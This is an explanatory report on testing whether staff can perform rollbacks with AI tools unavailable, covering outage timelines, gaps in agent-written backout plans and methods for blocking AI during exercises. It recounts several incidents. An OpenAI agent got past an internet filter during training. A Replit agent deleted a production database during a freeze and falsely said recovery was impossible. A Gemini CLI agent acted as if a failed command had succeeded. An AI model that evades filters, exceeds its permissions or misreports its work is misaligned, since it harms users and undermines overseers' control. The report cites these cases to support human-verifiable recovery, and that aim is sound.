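# Testing whether people can carry out a rollback without AI assistance

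## Why a rollback may have to be done without AI

A rollback returns a system to an earlier working state after a change has gone wrong. In the simplest case, an engineer releases a new version of a program, customers begin to see errors, and the engineer restores the old version. A rollback can be harder if customers have placed orders or reset passwords before anyone discovers the problem, because those changes need to be kept. Some effects also reach beyond the system and cannot be undone. For example, Vanlightly notes in *Remediation*, an essay on repairing the damage that AI systems do, that a recipient cannot unread an email. Such effects can only be offset by a new action, called a compensating action, such as a refund for a wrong charge.

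Engineers usually work from documents during a rollback. They write a backout plan before making a particular change, and it lists the steps for undoing that change. A runbook is a standing set of instructions for a recurring operational task or emergency, such as restoring a database, whatever the reason for restoring it. The two overlap because a backout plan can refer to a runbook for its routine parts.

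Time to restore is the time from a stated starting event until somebody has confirmed that the system is working correctly again. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest time to restore that the organization has decided to accept. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the largest loss of recent data, measured in time, that it has decided to accept. A company that copies its database every midnight and keeps no other record can lose almost 24 hours of data, so it cannot be sure of meeting an RPO of one hour. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* treats both objectives as ideas that executives already know, and they long predate AI. Both stay the same whether an engineer or a piece of software restores the system.

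An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as command lines, interfaces and other software. It can change a live system and also write the backout plan, which describes how to undo that change. When an engineer made a change by hand, at least one person had the knowledge behind the backout plan. An agent can produce both without anyone acquiring that knowledge.

### An invented example

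Suppose a company has 40 online services and keeps customer access records that determine which services each customer may use. An agent changes 1,200 of these records across all 40 services in 20 minutes, and the changes turn out to be wrong. The business can tolerate 4 hours of disruption, so its recovery time objective (RTO) is 4 hours. Four people are on call.

The agent's backout plan has three steps: restore a snapshot, replay legitimate later changes, and reconcile mismatches. A snapshot is a copy of the records at one moment before the change. Restoring it removes the agent's mistakes, but also every legitimate change since that moment, such as an upgrade that a customer bought at lunchtime. Somebody or something then has to replay those legitimate changes, which means finding them and making them again. Otherwise, the company loses all the access changes it has recorded since the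 snapshot, and the RPO sets how much of that loss it has agreed to accept. Reconciling means finding where the restored records and the 40 services differ, and deciding which is right.

Yu, a research manager at the market-research firm IDC, told ITPro that agents can make unwanted changes very quickly and on a large scale, and that the hard part is reversing them without also reversing legitimate actions from the same period.

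The agent processed one record a second. Four people working for the full 4 hours have 16 person-hours, or 48 seconds a record if they have to look at each one. That leaves no time for waking up, finding out what happened or agreeing on what to do. They may not need to look at every record, because a single command might restore the snapshot. Whether the other two steps can also be done faster depends on what the plan's author assumed about the reader.

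### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If asked whether this company can undo the change, three employees might all say yes but mean different things. The manager who approves changes means that a plan exists, since she has seen it attached to the request. The engineer who looks after the agents means that an AI can carry out the plan, perhaps because he has watched the agent do so on a test copy of the system. The head of operations means that people can carry it out, and she may be relying on what the other two have told her.

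Checking that a rollback plan exists takes a minute but provides little evidence that the plan will work. The agent's rehearsal is evidence of what the agent can do with its own permissions and speed, but not of whether people can complete the same steps in time. Success by people doesn't guarantee success by an agent either, since a person can telephone a supplier or walk into a server room. The invented company needs to know whether the four people on call can complete the rollback within 4 hours, using the access they actually have.

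Evidence for that claim has to come from a human-only test, in which people carry out a rollback while AI tools are deliberately unavailable. The rules may still allow ordinary fixed scripts. Such a test takes staff time, so it matters how often anyone would face a rollback without AI. Yu gives some reason to doubt that this would happen often. He told ITPro that AI is still usually an accelerator rather than a core part of how an application functions, so a company that loses it can mostly carry on. That is plausible for the application, but much less reassuring for a repair when an agent wrote the instructions and nobody else has tried them.

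### The provider is down

Most companies rent their AI from a provider, and the provider's service sometimes fails. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (which some reports call SpaceXAI) all had outages that affected some users at about the same time. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) wrote in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down together.

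The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' own notices and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The times for Claude also draw on Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status messages. The sources differ by a few minutes on when the outages began and by more on when OpenAI's ended.

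| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:26 a.m., first notice | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (xAI) | 6:30 a.m. | About 10:05 a.m. | An outage at its computing center in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | About 7:43 a.m. | Fix at about 8:17 a.m.; incident closed at 9:15 (ITPro) or 9:55 (Engadget) | A routing error |

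So for at least 34 minutes, from 7:43 to 8:17, all three companies had service problems at the same time. OpenAI recorded another period of errors later. The affected products included Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that an operations team might well want to use during a rollback.

Nobody has publicly established a common cause, and no vendor has linked the incidents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Two of the failures are plausibly linked, because Anthropic rents computing capacity from xAI's parent company at its Colossus 1 data center, and xAI apologized to "impacted compute partners" without naming them. When Engadget reported on the outage, Anthropic had not said whether its own trouble came from there. OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the others. Some users guessed that people shut out of Claude and Grok had overloaded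 ChatGPT, but OpenAI blamed the routing error. The three largest cloud companies reported no downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries a good deal of internet traffic, told ITPro that its services were running normally.

The failures also affected companies that build on these models. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, had problems that it attributed to Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. A Cursor customer may have no contract with the provider of either model. A second AI provider would have helped some users that morning, but Yu points out that the state of an existing conversation does not simply transfer to another model, so a replacement would start without whatever the first agent had worked out.

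None of this proves that anyone's rollback failed. Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates, which are much less severe than a full outage. xAI reported an outage that, according to Engadget, took Grok down for about three and a half hours. Neither Xinhua nor ITPro mentions a business that was in the middle of a repair at the time. But the episode does provide durations to compare with a recovery time objective (RTO).

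Pulsetic's record puts the Claude incident at 2 hours 57 minutes. If it had started at the same time as the fault in the invented company, four people who chose to wait for the AI would have had 1 hour and 3 minutes left. They would also have had little to help them decide whether to wait. Anthropic announced that it had identified the cause 15 minutes after its first notice, but it didn't announce a fix for another 2 hours and 25 minutes. International Business Times mentions a longer Claude outage, in June 2026, that lasted about seven hours. Waiting for that one to end would have taken about 3 hours longer than the 4 hours available.

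### The AI depends on the system that has failed

An AI provider's outage and a customer's bad change are usually unrelated, which limits the risk of needing a rollback while the AI is down. If an AI service were available 99 percent of the time, it would be unavailable for about one bad change in a hundred. That estimate doesn't apply when the fault that requires the rollback also makes the AI unavailable.

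An agent needs a working network, a model to call, somewhere to read logs, and a way to sign in. Thiemann, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told ITPro that service accounts, API keys (the credentials that programs use to identify themselves to one another) and identity systems can all become part of what a company must recover before its agents can work. If the invented company keeps the agent's sign-in details in the same system as its customers' access records, a bad change to that system may lock out the agent that was supposed to reverse it.

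The nearest documented case is an outage on the AI provider's side. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 23 July 2026 a network maintenance failure at one of its infrastructure providers disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Some users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's programming interface saw errors from 7:44 a.m. to 2:26 p.m. Pacific Time. Service began to recover at 11:16 a.m., but the infrastructure provider's automatic defenses against floods of hostile traffic then set off a second wave of disruption.

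A business with its own servers on the same failed network would have lost its systems and its AI together. OpenAI's account does not establish that this happened to anyone, so it supports the possibility of such a failure but does not show how often it occurs. The account also gives a reason to distrust the first sign of recovery, since a team that released its staff at 11:16 would have had to call them back.

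### The agent caused the fault and is under suspension

When an agent damages a system, the natural response is to switch it off. To repair the damage, it would need the same permissions it just misused, which in the invented company means the right to rewrite 1,200 customer records. The suspension may also cover many other agents, because any that run on the same model could do the same thing.

OpenAI restricted the use of its own AI models in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet look-ups and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and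 tool use makes a model an agent. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connects the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the length of the pause could not be known in advance.

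The measure shows a developer stopping a whole class of activity in response to the conduct of some agents. The press understood it as a pause in training, so it should not be treated as a case of customers losing agents they relied on. Working out what agents have done can also be a large job. ITPro reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of "petabytes of agent activity logs" in connection with the company's review of its agents' internet access. No team could read that much data manually.

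The invented company has a real choice about suspending its agent only if its people can manage without one. It could instead keep the agent running under close supervision or give the repair to a different agent, and either might be the right decision on the night. But if its people can't manage without an agent, the 4-hour limit will force the company to give one the same permissions again before anyone understands what went wrong.

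### The AI gives wrong advice about recovery

An AI can also be available and responsive but wrong. Vanlightly recounts a case from July 2025, when the software investor Jason Lemkin was using an agent from Replit, which sells an online programming service. The agent deleted Lemkin's live production database despite an instruction to touch nothing during a freeze on changes. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and that the data was permanently lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

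Vanlightly also describes a case from about the same time, in which a user of Google's Gemini CLI (an agent that works through a command line) asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had succeeded and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent could not reverse the operation, because its record of what it had done no longer matched the disk. Vanlightly concludes that the failures that cause such damage also impair an agent's ability to repair it.

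These two anecdotes are secondhand and concern systems more than a year old, so we can't estimate from them how often a current agent would make the same mistakes. They do show that an agent can rule out a recovery that would have worked, or act on a mistaken understanding of the system. Such bad advice can be harder to notice than an outage, where requests fail, because it can look exactly like good advice. The only protection is a person who knows enough about the system to doubt it.

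Lemkin was fortunate that the advice was to give up, because a single attempt was enough to disprove it. If the agent in the invented company recommended the wrong snapshot, the four people on call could restore it without seeing an error message and discover an hour later that they had wiped out a day of legitimate changes. To catch the mistake beforehand, they would need to know what the snapshot contains and what has happened since it was taken. Vanlightly asks whether an agent's logs hold enough information for a human to carry out the repair, and whether there are backups that a human can use. Nobody in the invented company has yet asked those questions about the agent's three-step plan.

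## Finding the steps in a backout plan that only an AI can carry out

An agent that writes a backout plan leaves out what it already has, including its own login, the tools that somebody connected to it and its notes from earlier work. An engineer who writes "switch to the standby database" also leaves things out, but her colleagues already know the login, the command and the sign that it worked. The people on call may not have what the agent left out, so its plan can be in clear English and still be useless to them. A manager who reads "reconcile mismatches" can agree with the step without noticing that the plan doesn't explain how to do it. Searching the plan for the word "agent" probably won't find these gaps, because the agent had no reason to mention itself.

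### AWS DevOps Agent

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells an agent that investigates faults in customers' systems and writes plans for fixing them. The agent was called AWS DevOps Agent for most of 2026 and had become AWS Ops Agent by December. According to AWS's product overview, the plans include specific actions for resolving an incident, confirming the result and reverting the changes if necessary. The product also supplies "agent-ready instructions" that another agent can implement, such as a code improvement for Kiro, AWS's coding agent.

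According to an AWS guide for on-call engineers, DevOps Agent takes between 90 seconds and 3 minutes to write a plan after it has found the cause of a fault. The plan typically has five phases: record the current state, confirm the fault, apply the fix, check that it worked and, if it didn't, revert it. Each step includes an exact command with the names of the customer's resources already filled in. In the guide's example, the fix adds a network rule so that a load balancer, which shares traffic among servers, can check whether those servers are healthy. The last phase is a backout plan for the fix, so it leaves the original fault in place.

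An engineer who knows AWS's command line could use much of this by copying the commands, and she would have the same permissions as Kiro, which uses her credentials in this setup. But the engineer in the guide asks Kiro to fetch the plan, apply the fix, check the result and run the rollback, and never types the commands herself. A team could work like this for a year without anyone learning where to find a plan or how to run one by hand.

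DevOps Agent keeps the plan in its own journal. According to a September 2026 entry in AWS's *Document history*, customers can read the summary with an ordinary typed command, without asking a model. They still need AWS's service to be working, unless they saved a copy elsewhere before the change.

AWS has also published a design in which the plan passes directly to a second agent, Kiro. When DevOps Agent finishes a plan, one program puts its summary and steps in a queue, and another turns them into a prompt for Kiro. Kiro runs unattended, edits the customer's code and submits the edit for approval. The only human step is a developer's approval, after which an automatic process deploys the edit.

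Kiro also reads a standing file about the code, which describes each folder's purpose, lists the files Kiro must leave alone, limits each repair to three files and forbids changes if the prompt is ambiguous. The plan can therefore omit all of this. People can read the file too, but someone who has only the plan won't know she needs it. She may also have approved dozens of these edits without ever making one.

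Customers don't have to depend on an AI for any of this. AWS suggests on its product page that they hand agent-ready specifications to a coding agent "or a colleague", and in December 2026 it added instructions for completing a plan's manual steps. Customers become dependent when their staff always choose the agent, which is quicker.

### Six kinds of hidden assumption

The sample steps below are invented. The six kinds come from reasoning about what an agent has that people may lack, not from studying failed rollbacks, so the list may be incomplete.

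A step such as "Revert the route change with the operations role" is only useful to someone who can use that role. In August 2026, Takayama tested DevOps Agent's new ability to make changes itself (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, 2026). After Takayama clicked an Approve button, the agent restored a missing network route, using its own role and temporary credentials that covered only the approved operation. Approving a change this way doesn't show that the approver could have made it from their own account. The same problem arises when the agent reaches a system through a tool interface and people have no equivalent screen or command.

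Takayama also found a step that the agent could not carry out. Its plan for another fault included adding a firewall rule, but AWS had not put that operation on the list of changes the agent may make. The agent also refuses to delete resources, so operators delete them with their own credentials. A single plan may therefore need both an agent and a person to carry out different steps.

A plan can also depend on facts that exist only in the agent's memory or logs. "Restore the snapshot from the earlier analysis" is clear to an agent that still has the analysis, but a person may not know which snapshot to restore. In AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, DevOps Agent logs its findings, the code changes it reviewed, the actions it recommended and the timeline of events. Staff can open its investigations in a web application, but they may need the facts when that application is down or when nobody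 remembers which investigation to open. Naming the snapshot in the plan takes a few seconds and saves people from having to look it up.

Some steps are easy to do once but impossible for a small team to do everywhere at the same time. One example is "Watch all 40 services during the restore and stop any that grant the wrong access." Software can open 40 connections, but four people would have to watch ten services each. A plan with many steps can cause the same difficulty, even if every step is simple, because people lose their place and need breaks.

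The step "Reconcile any inconsistencies" requires judgement but includes no rule. Suppose a customer's access record lists the basic service but the billing system shows a payment for the premium one. A model will probably produce an answer, though it may produce a different one next time. Four people will have to stop and agree on a policy, possibly in the middle of the night. The step could instead be to keep any access that has a matching payment, restore the earlier value where there is no payment, and send conflicting payment records to a named manager. Human experts also write vague steps, but usually for colleagues who know the policy.

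A short time limit can be enough to make a step impossible for a person. For the step "cancel the restore within 30 seconds if more than 5 percent of requests fail", a person would have to notice the graph, understand it and type a command in that time. The step needs automation, but a fixed script can do it without an AI by comparing the failure rate with the limit and canceling the restore. The rules of a human-only test may allow such a script.

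The last kind of step is the check at the end. "Confirm that customer access looks normal" leaves the decision to whoever reads the results, which may be a model. Microsoft presents it as an advantage that its Azure SRE Agent now verifies whether a fix worked and reports the result, a check an engineer used to do manually. If the agent is off, people need something they can observe for themselves. At the invented company, they could run a script that counts the records that still differ from their correct values, then log in to each of the 40 services from a test account.

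### Rollback inside the agent's own software

In some recent research systems, a person might have no written plan to follow. The rollback happens in the agent's runtime, the software that runs the agent and passes its requests to tools.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that saves a checkpoint each time an AI agent makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the files in the agent's workspace and the agent's context, meaning the text the model is working from. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The runtime restores the files and context from that checkpoint, adds the note, and lets the agent try again. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of 82 engineering tasks without the runtime and 87.8 percent with it.

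Further tests removed one part of the system at a time. Success fell to 43.9 percent when the runtime didn't restore the files, to 65.9 percent when it didn't restore the context, and to 51.2 percent when it didn't supply the notes. So the agent's recovery depended heavily on information about its own earlier attempts, as well as on getting the files back. These percentages can't predict how people would do, but a person taking over would want the notes, and the runtime writes them for the agent. AgentRewind also can't undo anything outside the workspace, such as a request to an external service. All 1,200 access changes in the invented company could be requests of that kind.

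*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) went further by including remote services. Its runtime sits between the agent and the service and records a compensating action for each change. To roll back, it carries out those actions in reverse order, then restores the local files and running programs. It rejects a request in advance if it can't compensate for it. The prototype does this only for databases that use SQL, a standard database language. In tests on system and database administration, the extra work made tasks take 1 to 3 percent longer.

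A person can start a Planarian rollback and choose the point to return to, and the restoration then doesn't require a model. That makes it closer to a fixed script than to an agent, so an organization could reasonably allow it in a human-only test if the runtime still works with every model switched off. It wouldn't solve the invented company's problem, though. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses. Their method restores the old values in the rows the agent modified, so it would also remove any upgrade a customer had bought in the meantime.

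In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27 had any mechanism for rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving information. They also point out that AppWorld and τ-bench, two well-known tests of agents' actions, score whether an action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

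The survey isn't presented as covering the whole field, and it appeared in June, before AgentRewind and Planarian. Its total of 27 also combines works on reverting an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the last is rarer than one might assume from the total.

### Reviewing each step

A reviewer can look for all six kinds of assumption with one procedure, which requires the plan, the on-call list and a record of each account's permissions.

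1. Split the plan until each step is a single action for one person or one fixed script, or the same action repeated over a list of items.
2. For every step, write down the actor, the permission, the information, the tool, the duration and the check that shows whether the step worked.
3. Imagine that every AI model is off. Reject the step if any of the six entries needs one, or if nobody can fill in an entry.
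4. If people must repeat a step for many items, multiply the number of items by the time per item and divide by the number of people.
5. Add the durations of all the steps that have to follow one another. Reject the plan if the total exceeds the recovery time objective (RTO).
6. Rewrite whatever failed and review the new version from the beginning.

The entries need to be specific enough for someone else to look up. For example, "the on-call database engineer, using the emergency account" can be checked against a list, but "an engineer with admin access" could mean many people. Scripts need the same attention as people, because a script with a harmless name may send its data to an AI model. The reviewer should read the script, or search it and the programs it calls for the addresses and keys of AI providers.

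For the invented company's plan, the entries might look like this:

| Entry | Restore a snapshot | Replay legitimate later changes | Reconcile mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anyone on call | The agent | The agent |
| Permission | The on-call database account | The agent's account | The agent's account |
| Information | The snapshot's name, which is only in the agent's log | No list of legitimate changes | No rule for deciding which record is right |
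| Tool | A standard database command | The agent's tool interface | A model |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Check | Not stated | Not stated | A model judges whether access looks normal |

All three steps fail. To fix the snapshot step, somebody only has to add the snapshot's name, time a practice restore and write a check. The other two steps need a different method.

This procedure is a reasoned proposal, and we don't know how often it misses dependencies. It relies on the reviewer being willing to leave an entry blank when she doesn't know the answer. If the company makes the six entries a required form, the agent will probably fill them in too, and some of its answers may be plausible but wrong.

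### Estimating the labour

The estimate for a repeated step is simple:

time needed = number of items × time per item ÷ number of people

Suppose a person in the invented company needs 90 seconds to open an access record, compare it with the services, decide what it should contain and correct it. The 1,200 records would take 30 person-hours, or 7.5 hours for the four people on call, which exceeds the 4-hour limit. Eight people could finish in 3 hours 45 minutes if they all started at once and never needed to consult one another.

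At 90 seconds per record, four people could get through 640 records before the time limit. A script would therefore have to handle at least 560 records, even if the rest of the rollback took no time.

In a repaired plan, just before the agent changes a record, the company saves the old value and the agent's new value in a list kept outside the agent's own systems. During the rollback, a fixed script compares this list with the current records. If a record still contains the agent's value, the script restores the old one. If it contains anything else, somebody has changed it since, so the script leaves it alone and adds it to a separate list for people to examine. The script changes only records that the agent changed, so most of the replay step is no longer needed.

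Suppose the script restores 1,080 records and leaves 120. At 90 seconds each, those would take 3 person-hours, or 45 minutes for four people. This estimate leaves some room for error. At 3 minutes per record, the team would need 90 minutes, compared with 15 hours under the original plan. If one person had to coordinate, the other three would need an hour at 90 seconds per record.

The script would remove access that a customer had legitimately bought if the agent had also wrongly given her the same access, because the current value would match the agent's value. Checking the payment records would catch this. The figure of 120 is a guess until somebody runs the script in a mode that counts the records without changing them, and it will tend to grow the longer the fault goes unnoticed.

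The time per item matters most in this formula. The company can get a first figure by timing a few on-call staff on perhaps 20 records, including some awkward ones. The result is a minimum time, because the formula assumes that people divide the work evenly and never wait for one another. It also leaves out the time to get started, run the script and check the result, all of which reduce the time margin.

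### The cold-reader check

The reviewer may know the system so well that she fills gaps in the plan without noticing them. A cold reader, who is qualified to do the rollback but did not help write the plan, is more likely to stop at those gaps.

Nuclear power plants have long used a version of this check. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had plants rewrite their emergency procedures, and in 1982 it published *Guidelines for the Preparation of Emergency Operating Procedures* (NUREG-0899). The guidelines call for a program of verification and validation. Verification usually means comparing a procedure with its technical sources and the plant's writing rules, and validation means checking whether operators can use it.

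Several of the guidelines' aims apply to a backout plan. Operators should be able to follow the procedure without confusion or delay. The controls and instruments it mentions should exist, and their labels and units should match the text. The language and level of detail should suit the smallest crew that might be on duty and its training and experience. Plants can test the procedure by discussing it around a table, walking through it in the control room, or using it in a simulator.

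To check a backout plan, an observer could give the cold reader the plan on paper and a computer with no AI tools. At each step, the reader opens the screen she would use, finds the account and the information, and explains what she would type and what result she would expect, but doesn't change anything. The observer records every question and guess without helping. If the plan mentions the "entitlements store" and the only system she can find is called "customer access", the plan has the wrong label. If she would ask a colleague which snapshot to use, the plan is missing that information.

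The reader should be the least experienced person who could be on call alone, because a very experienced engineer may already know where the snapshots are and carry on even if the plan doesn't say. The next version needs a new reader, because the first one has seen the answers. Unlike a tabletop exercise, in which a team talks through a whole incident, this check focuses on the plan's wording and on whether each thing in it exists. It can't show that the script works or that four people will finish in time.

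Verification and validation has better support than any other check here, because nuclear plants have used it for decades. Applying it to plans written by an agent is still a proposal. Plant operators also train repeatedly on a fairly stable set of procedures, while a software company may make hundreds of changes a week, each with its own backout plan, and can't find a cold reader for all of them. A reasonable compromise would be to use cold readers for the runbooks that many plans share and for any single change that could do damage on the scale of the 1,200 records.

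### Asking a second AI to review the plan

A company could have another AI review every plan at little cost. The AI can find blank entries, vague verbs such as "reconcile" and scripts that call an AI provider, and it can check the two-hundredth plan as thoroughly as the first. The company could then use the findings to decide which plans most need a human reviewer.

But the second AI may also assume that whoever carries out the plan can do what an AI can. It may have the same logs and tools as the first, and a model can follow an instruction like "compare all the records and fix the discrepancies." Telling it that people will carry out the plan should help, but it still has to guess what those people know and which accounts they have. A model from another company might make different mistakes, but it would also have to guess. The reviewing AI should at least receive only the plan and the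 documents that the on-call staff would have, so that it can't use the agent's log to fill gaps in the plan.

In experiments by Zhuang and colleagues, a second model reviewed each action that an agent proposed and blocked those it classified as unsafe. With GPT-5.4 the agent did markedly worse than without a reviewer, and with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini it did about the same. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show that a model would be bad at finding hidden assumptions, which is a different job, but it is a reason to measure the reviewer's performance before relying on it.

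The company can test the AI reviewer on plans whose faults it already knows. It could take ten plans that cold readers have successfully followed, copy each one and damage the copies, for instance by deleting a snapshot's name or replacing a rule with "resolve as appropriate". It would then give all 20 to the AI reviewer and count how many damaged plans it rejects and how many good ones it passes. These counts would make it easy to spot an AI that approves nearly everything or objects to every plan.

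## Taking AI tools away for the test

The organizers of a rollback test need to define "without AI" before they switch anything off, and they should base the definition on the failure they want to rehearse. If a company just asks its staff to carry out a rollback "without AI", one engineer may stop using agents but keep asking a chatbot what an error message means. Another may close the chatbot but still read the AI summary above her search results, and both could honestly say that they followed the instruction.

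### Four meanings of "without AI"

The conditions below run from the weakest to the strongest, and each adds a restriction to the one above it.

| Condition | What people may still use | Failure it represents |
|---|---|---|
| No agent may act | Assistants that answer questions, AI features in other products, any fixed script | The company has suspended its agents, or the fault has locked them out |
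| No assistant either | AI features in search, monitoring and vendor consoles, any fixed script | The company's AI provider is down, or staff no longer trust its advice |
| No AI features anywhere | Any fixed script | Several providers are down, or the company can't reach any of them |
| No AI-written scripts either | Fixed scripts that people wrote | The company no longer trusts anything its agents produced |

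If a company has suspended an AI agent for damaging customer records, its engineers can probably still ask an assistant how to repair them, so a test that bars assistants would be harder than the real failure. An outage at the AI provider takes away the assistant too, although a search engine that uses another company's model may still write summaries. Switching off AI features everywhere simulates a wider outage. It also suits a company that doesn't know which AI providers its monitoring and cloud products depend on, because the company can't predict which features it would lose in an outage.

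Studies that compare work with and without AI differ in which tools they ban. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) had 16 programmers do some tasks without generative AI, the kind that writes text or code. It barred autocomplete that used a language model but allowed older kinds, as well as search engines, which sometimes use AI internally. *ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with ten programmers, also barred the group without AI from using AI overviews in web searches. A company has to be just as specific about which tools it takes away. For example, it might keep an alarm that sounds at a fixed error rate but turn off the panel that explains the alarm in sentences.

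Most tests should allow fixed scripts, even if an AI wrote them. A saved and tested script runs without a model, so it works during an AI outage. It also follows the same rules every time, and engineers can read it well before they need it. An assistant writes its answer during the rollback, so nobody has had a chance to test it. The exemption should therefore cover only scripts that existed before the exercise and never call a model. Having an assistant repair a script during the exercise counts as AI assistance.

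A test might bar AI-written scripts because an agent that misunderstood the access records when it changed them may have built the same misunderstanding into the script for changing them back. In the invented company, the repaired plan relies on a script for most of the 1,200 records, and four people can't correct them all by hand within 4 hours. An exercise without any script would only confirm that, so the company would do better to have an engineer write a replacement script and then test whether the team can use it.

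### Withdrawing the tools

The organizers begin by listing everything in the rollback that uses AI. They can ask on-call staff which tools they normally open during an incident, search network logs for the addresses of AI providers, and check the settings in each vendor's console. Hospitals keep a similar list for when electronic health records are unavailable. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the US government's office for health information technology, recommends listing all connections between systems and having staff review the list every six months or every year. An AI list probably needs more frequent review, because vendors can add AI features to products the company already has.

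The list should also show what else each AI does. If the invented company's agent also handles ordinary access requests, switching it off would stop customers from getting what they paid for. The organizers could instead remove only its permission to change the systems in the test, or run the exercise on a copy of those systems.

Next, the organizers should check that no agent is halfway through a live change, then disable the agents' accounts and keys, end their open sessions and pause any scheduled job that starts an agent. An agent that uses an engineer's own login, as Kiro does in the AWS setup, will keep working after the company has disabled every agent account, so the organizers have to remove it from the engineer's computer or block its connection to the model. They should also write down how to reverse each change and try the reversal once in advance.

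Embedded features come next, including search summaries, code completion, chat panels in cloud consoles and automatic summaries of incident tickets. An administrator can turn some of them off for the participants alone. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends giving people who work without AI a placeholder interface, with the same layout but no working AI features. This matters when timing engineers, because an unfamiliar screen will slow them down for a reason unrelated to AI. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, some programmers similarly wrote code in Cursor when they could use AI and in VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, when they couldn't. They did this to avoid using an AI feature by accident.

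Personal accounts are harder to block, because an engineer can take out her own phone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one of the more thorough attempts to block AI tools, in an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. Participants worked on laptops and smartphones that the researchers supplied. For the internet group, firewalls on the network and on each device blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including AI search overviews, and software recorded which applications people used. The researchers also banned email, messaging and chatrooms so nobody could ask for outside help.

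A company can copy the loaned devices and the firewalls, but it shouldn't copy the ban on messages, because people in a real rollback need to call each other and their suppliers. It can ask participants to put their own phones away and ask colleagues outside the exercise not to consult an AI for them. The company can't enforce either request, so the block will partly depend on trust.

Before the timed test starts, somebody should try to get around the block from each participant's computer. She sends a question to every assistant on the list, tries to start the agent, and runs a web search that normally produces an AI summary. No assistant should answer, the agent should not start, and no summary should appear. She then checks that the permitted tools still work by opening the backout plan and running the rollback script in the mode that counts records without changing them. This second check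 is needed because a firewall rule meant to block a cloud company's AI service could easily block its database console too.

### Recording breaches

Some people will use AI anyway. In an experiment described in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a warning appeared whenever a member of the group without AI left the task page. The researchers still found direct signs of AI use, such as pasted parts of a chatbot conversation, for 6 percent of that group. They suspected another 7 percent, who had left the page and whose answers had suddenly grown by as much as the answers of people using the assistant. The participants were strangers doing a task for a reward, so the 13 percent can't be used to predict what a company's engineers would do, but it suggests that a warning on the screen isn't enough to prevent AI use.

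Undetected AI use makes people look more capable of working alone than they are. Screen recordings help detect it and have been practical with programmers. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) let participants use the internet in both conditions and recorded every session, with consent, partly to check that nobody used an AI assistant when it wasn't allowed. For a rollback, the organizers could combine recordings with network logs and ask participants directly at the end whether they had used AI.

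Participants are more likely to answer that question truthfully if they won't be punished for what they admit. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a programmer in the group without AI admitted in the exit questionnaire to having used it. The researchers moved the result to the group with AI, after checking that the programmer's experience with AI matched that group's. A single team has no second group, but the organizers can relabel individual steps instead. For each breach, they would log the time, the tool, the question, the answer and the step it affected, then mark that step as AI-assisted. Any later step that relied on the answer, such as the name of the right snapshot, needs the same mark.

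*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems, says that evaluators usually can't anticipate every form of contamination and should report what they did about it. A company should likewise record which tools it blocked, which it couldn't block and what checks it made.

### Stopping the exercise

A rollback exercise on a live system can damage that system. In *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) recommend that the test director and every member of the test team be able to end a test immediately if it might cause a catastrophic disruption, if it endangers someone, or if there is doubt about the security of the organization or its data. They also recommend including the stopping procedure and emergency telephone numbers in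 the plan that people use during the test, so that nobody has to look for them.

The procedure for stopping the test also has to cover how to turn the AI back on. One named person should hold the instructions and the access to restore it, and she shouldn't be a participant, because participants will be busy with the fault. She can restore the assistant first, since it only gives advice, and give an agent back its permission to change records only if people can't stop the damage themselves. The organizers should agree beforehand on what would trigger a stop. In the invented company, one trigger could be a real customer losing access she had paid for.

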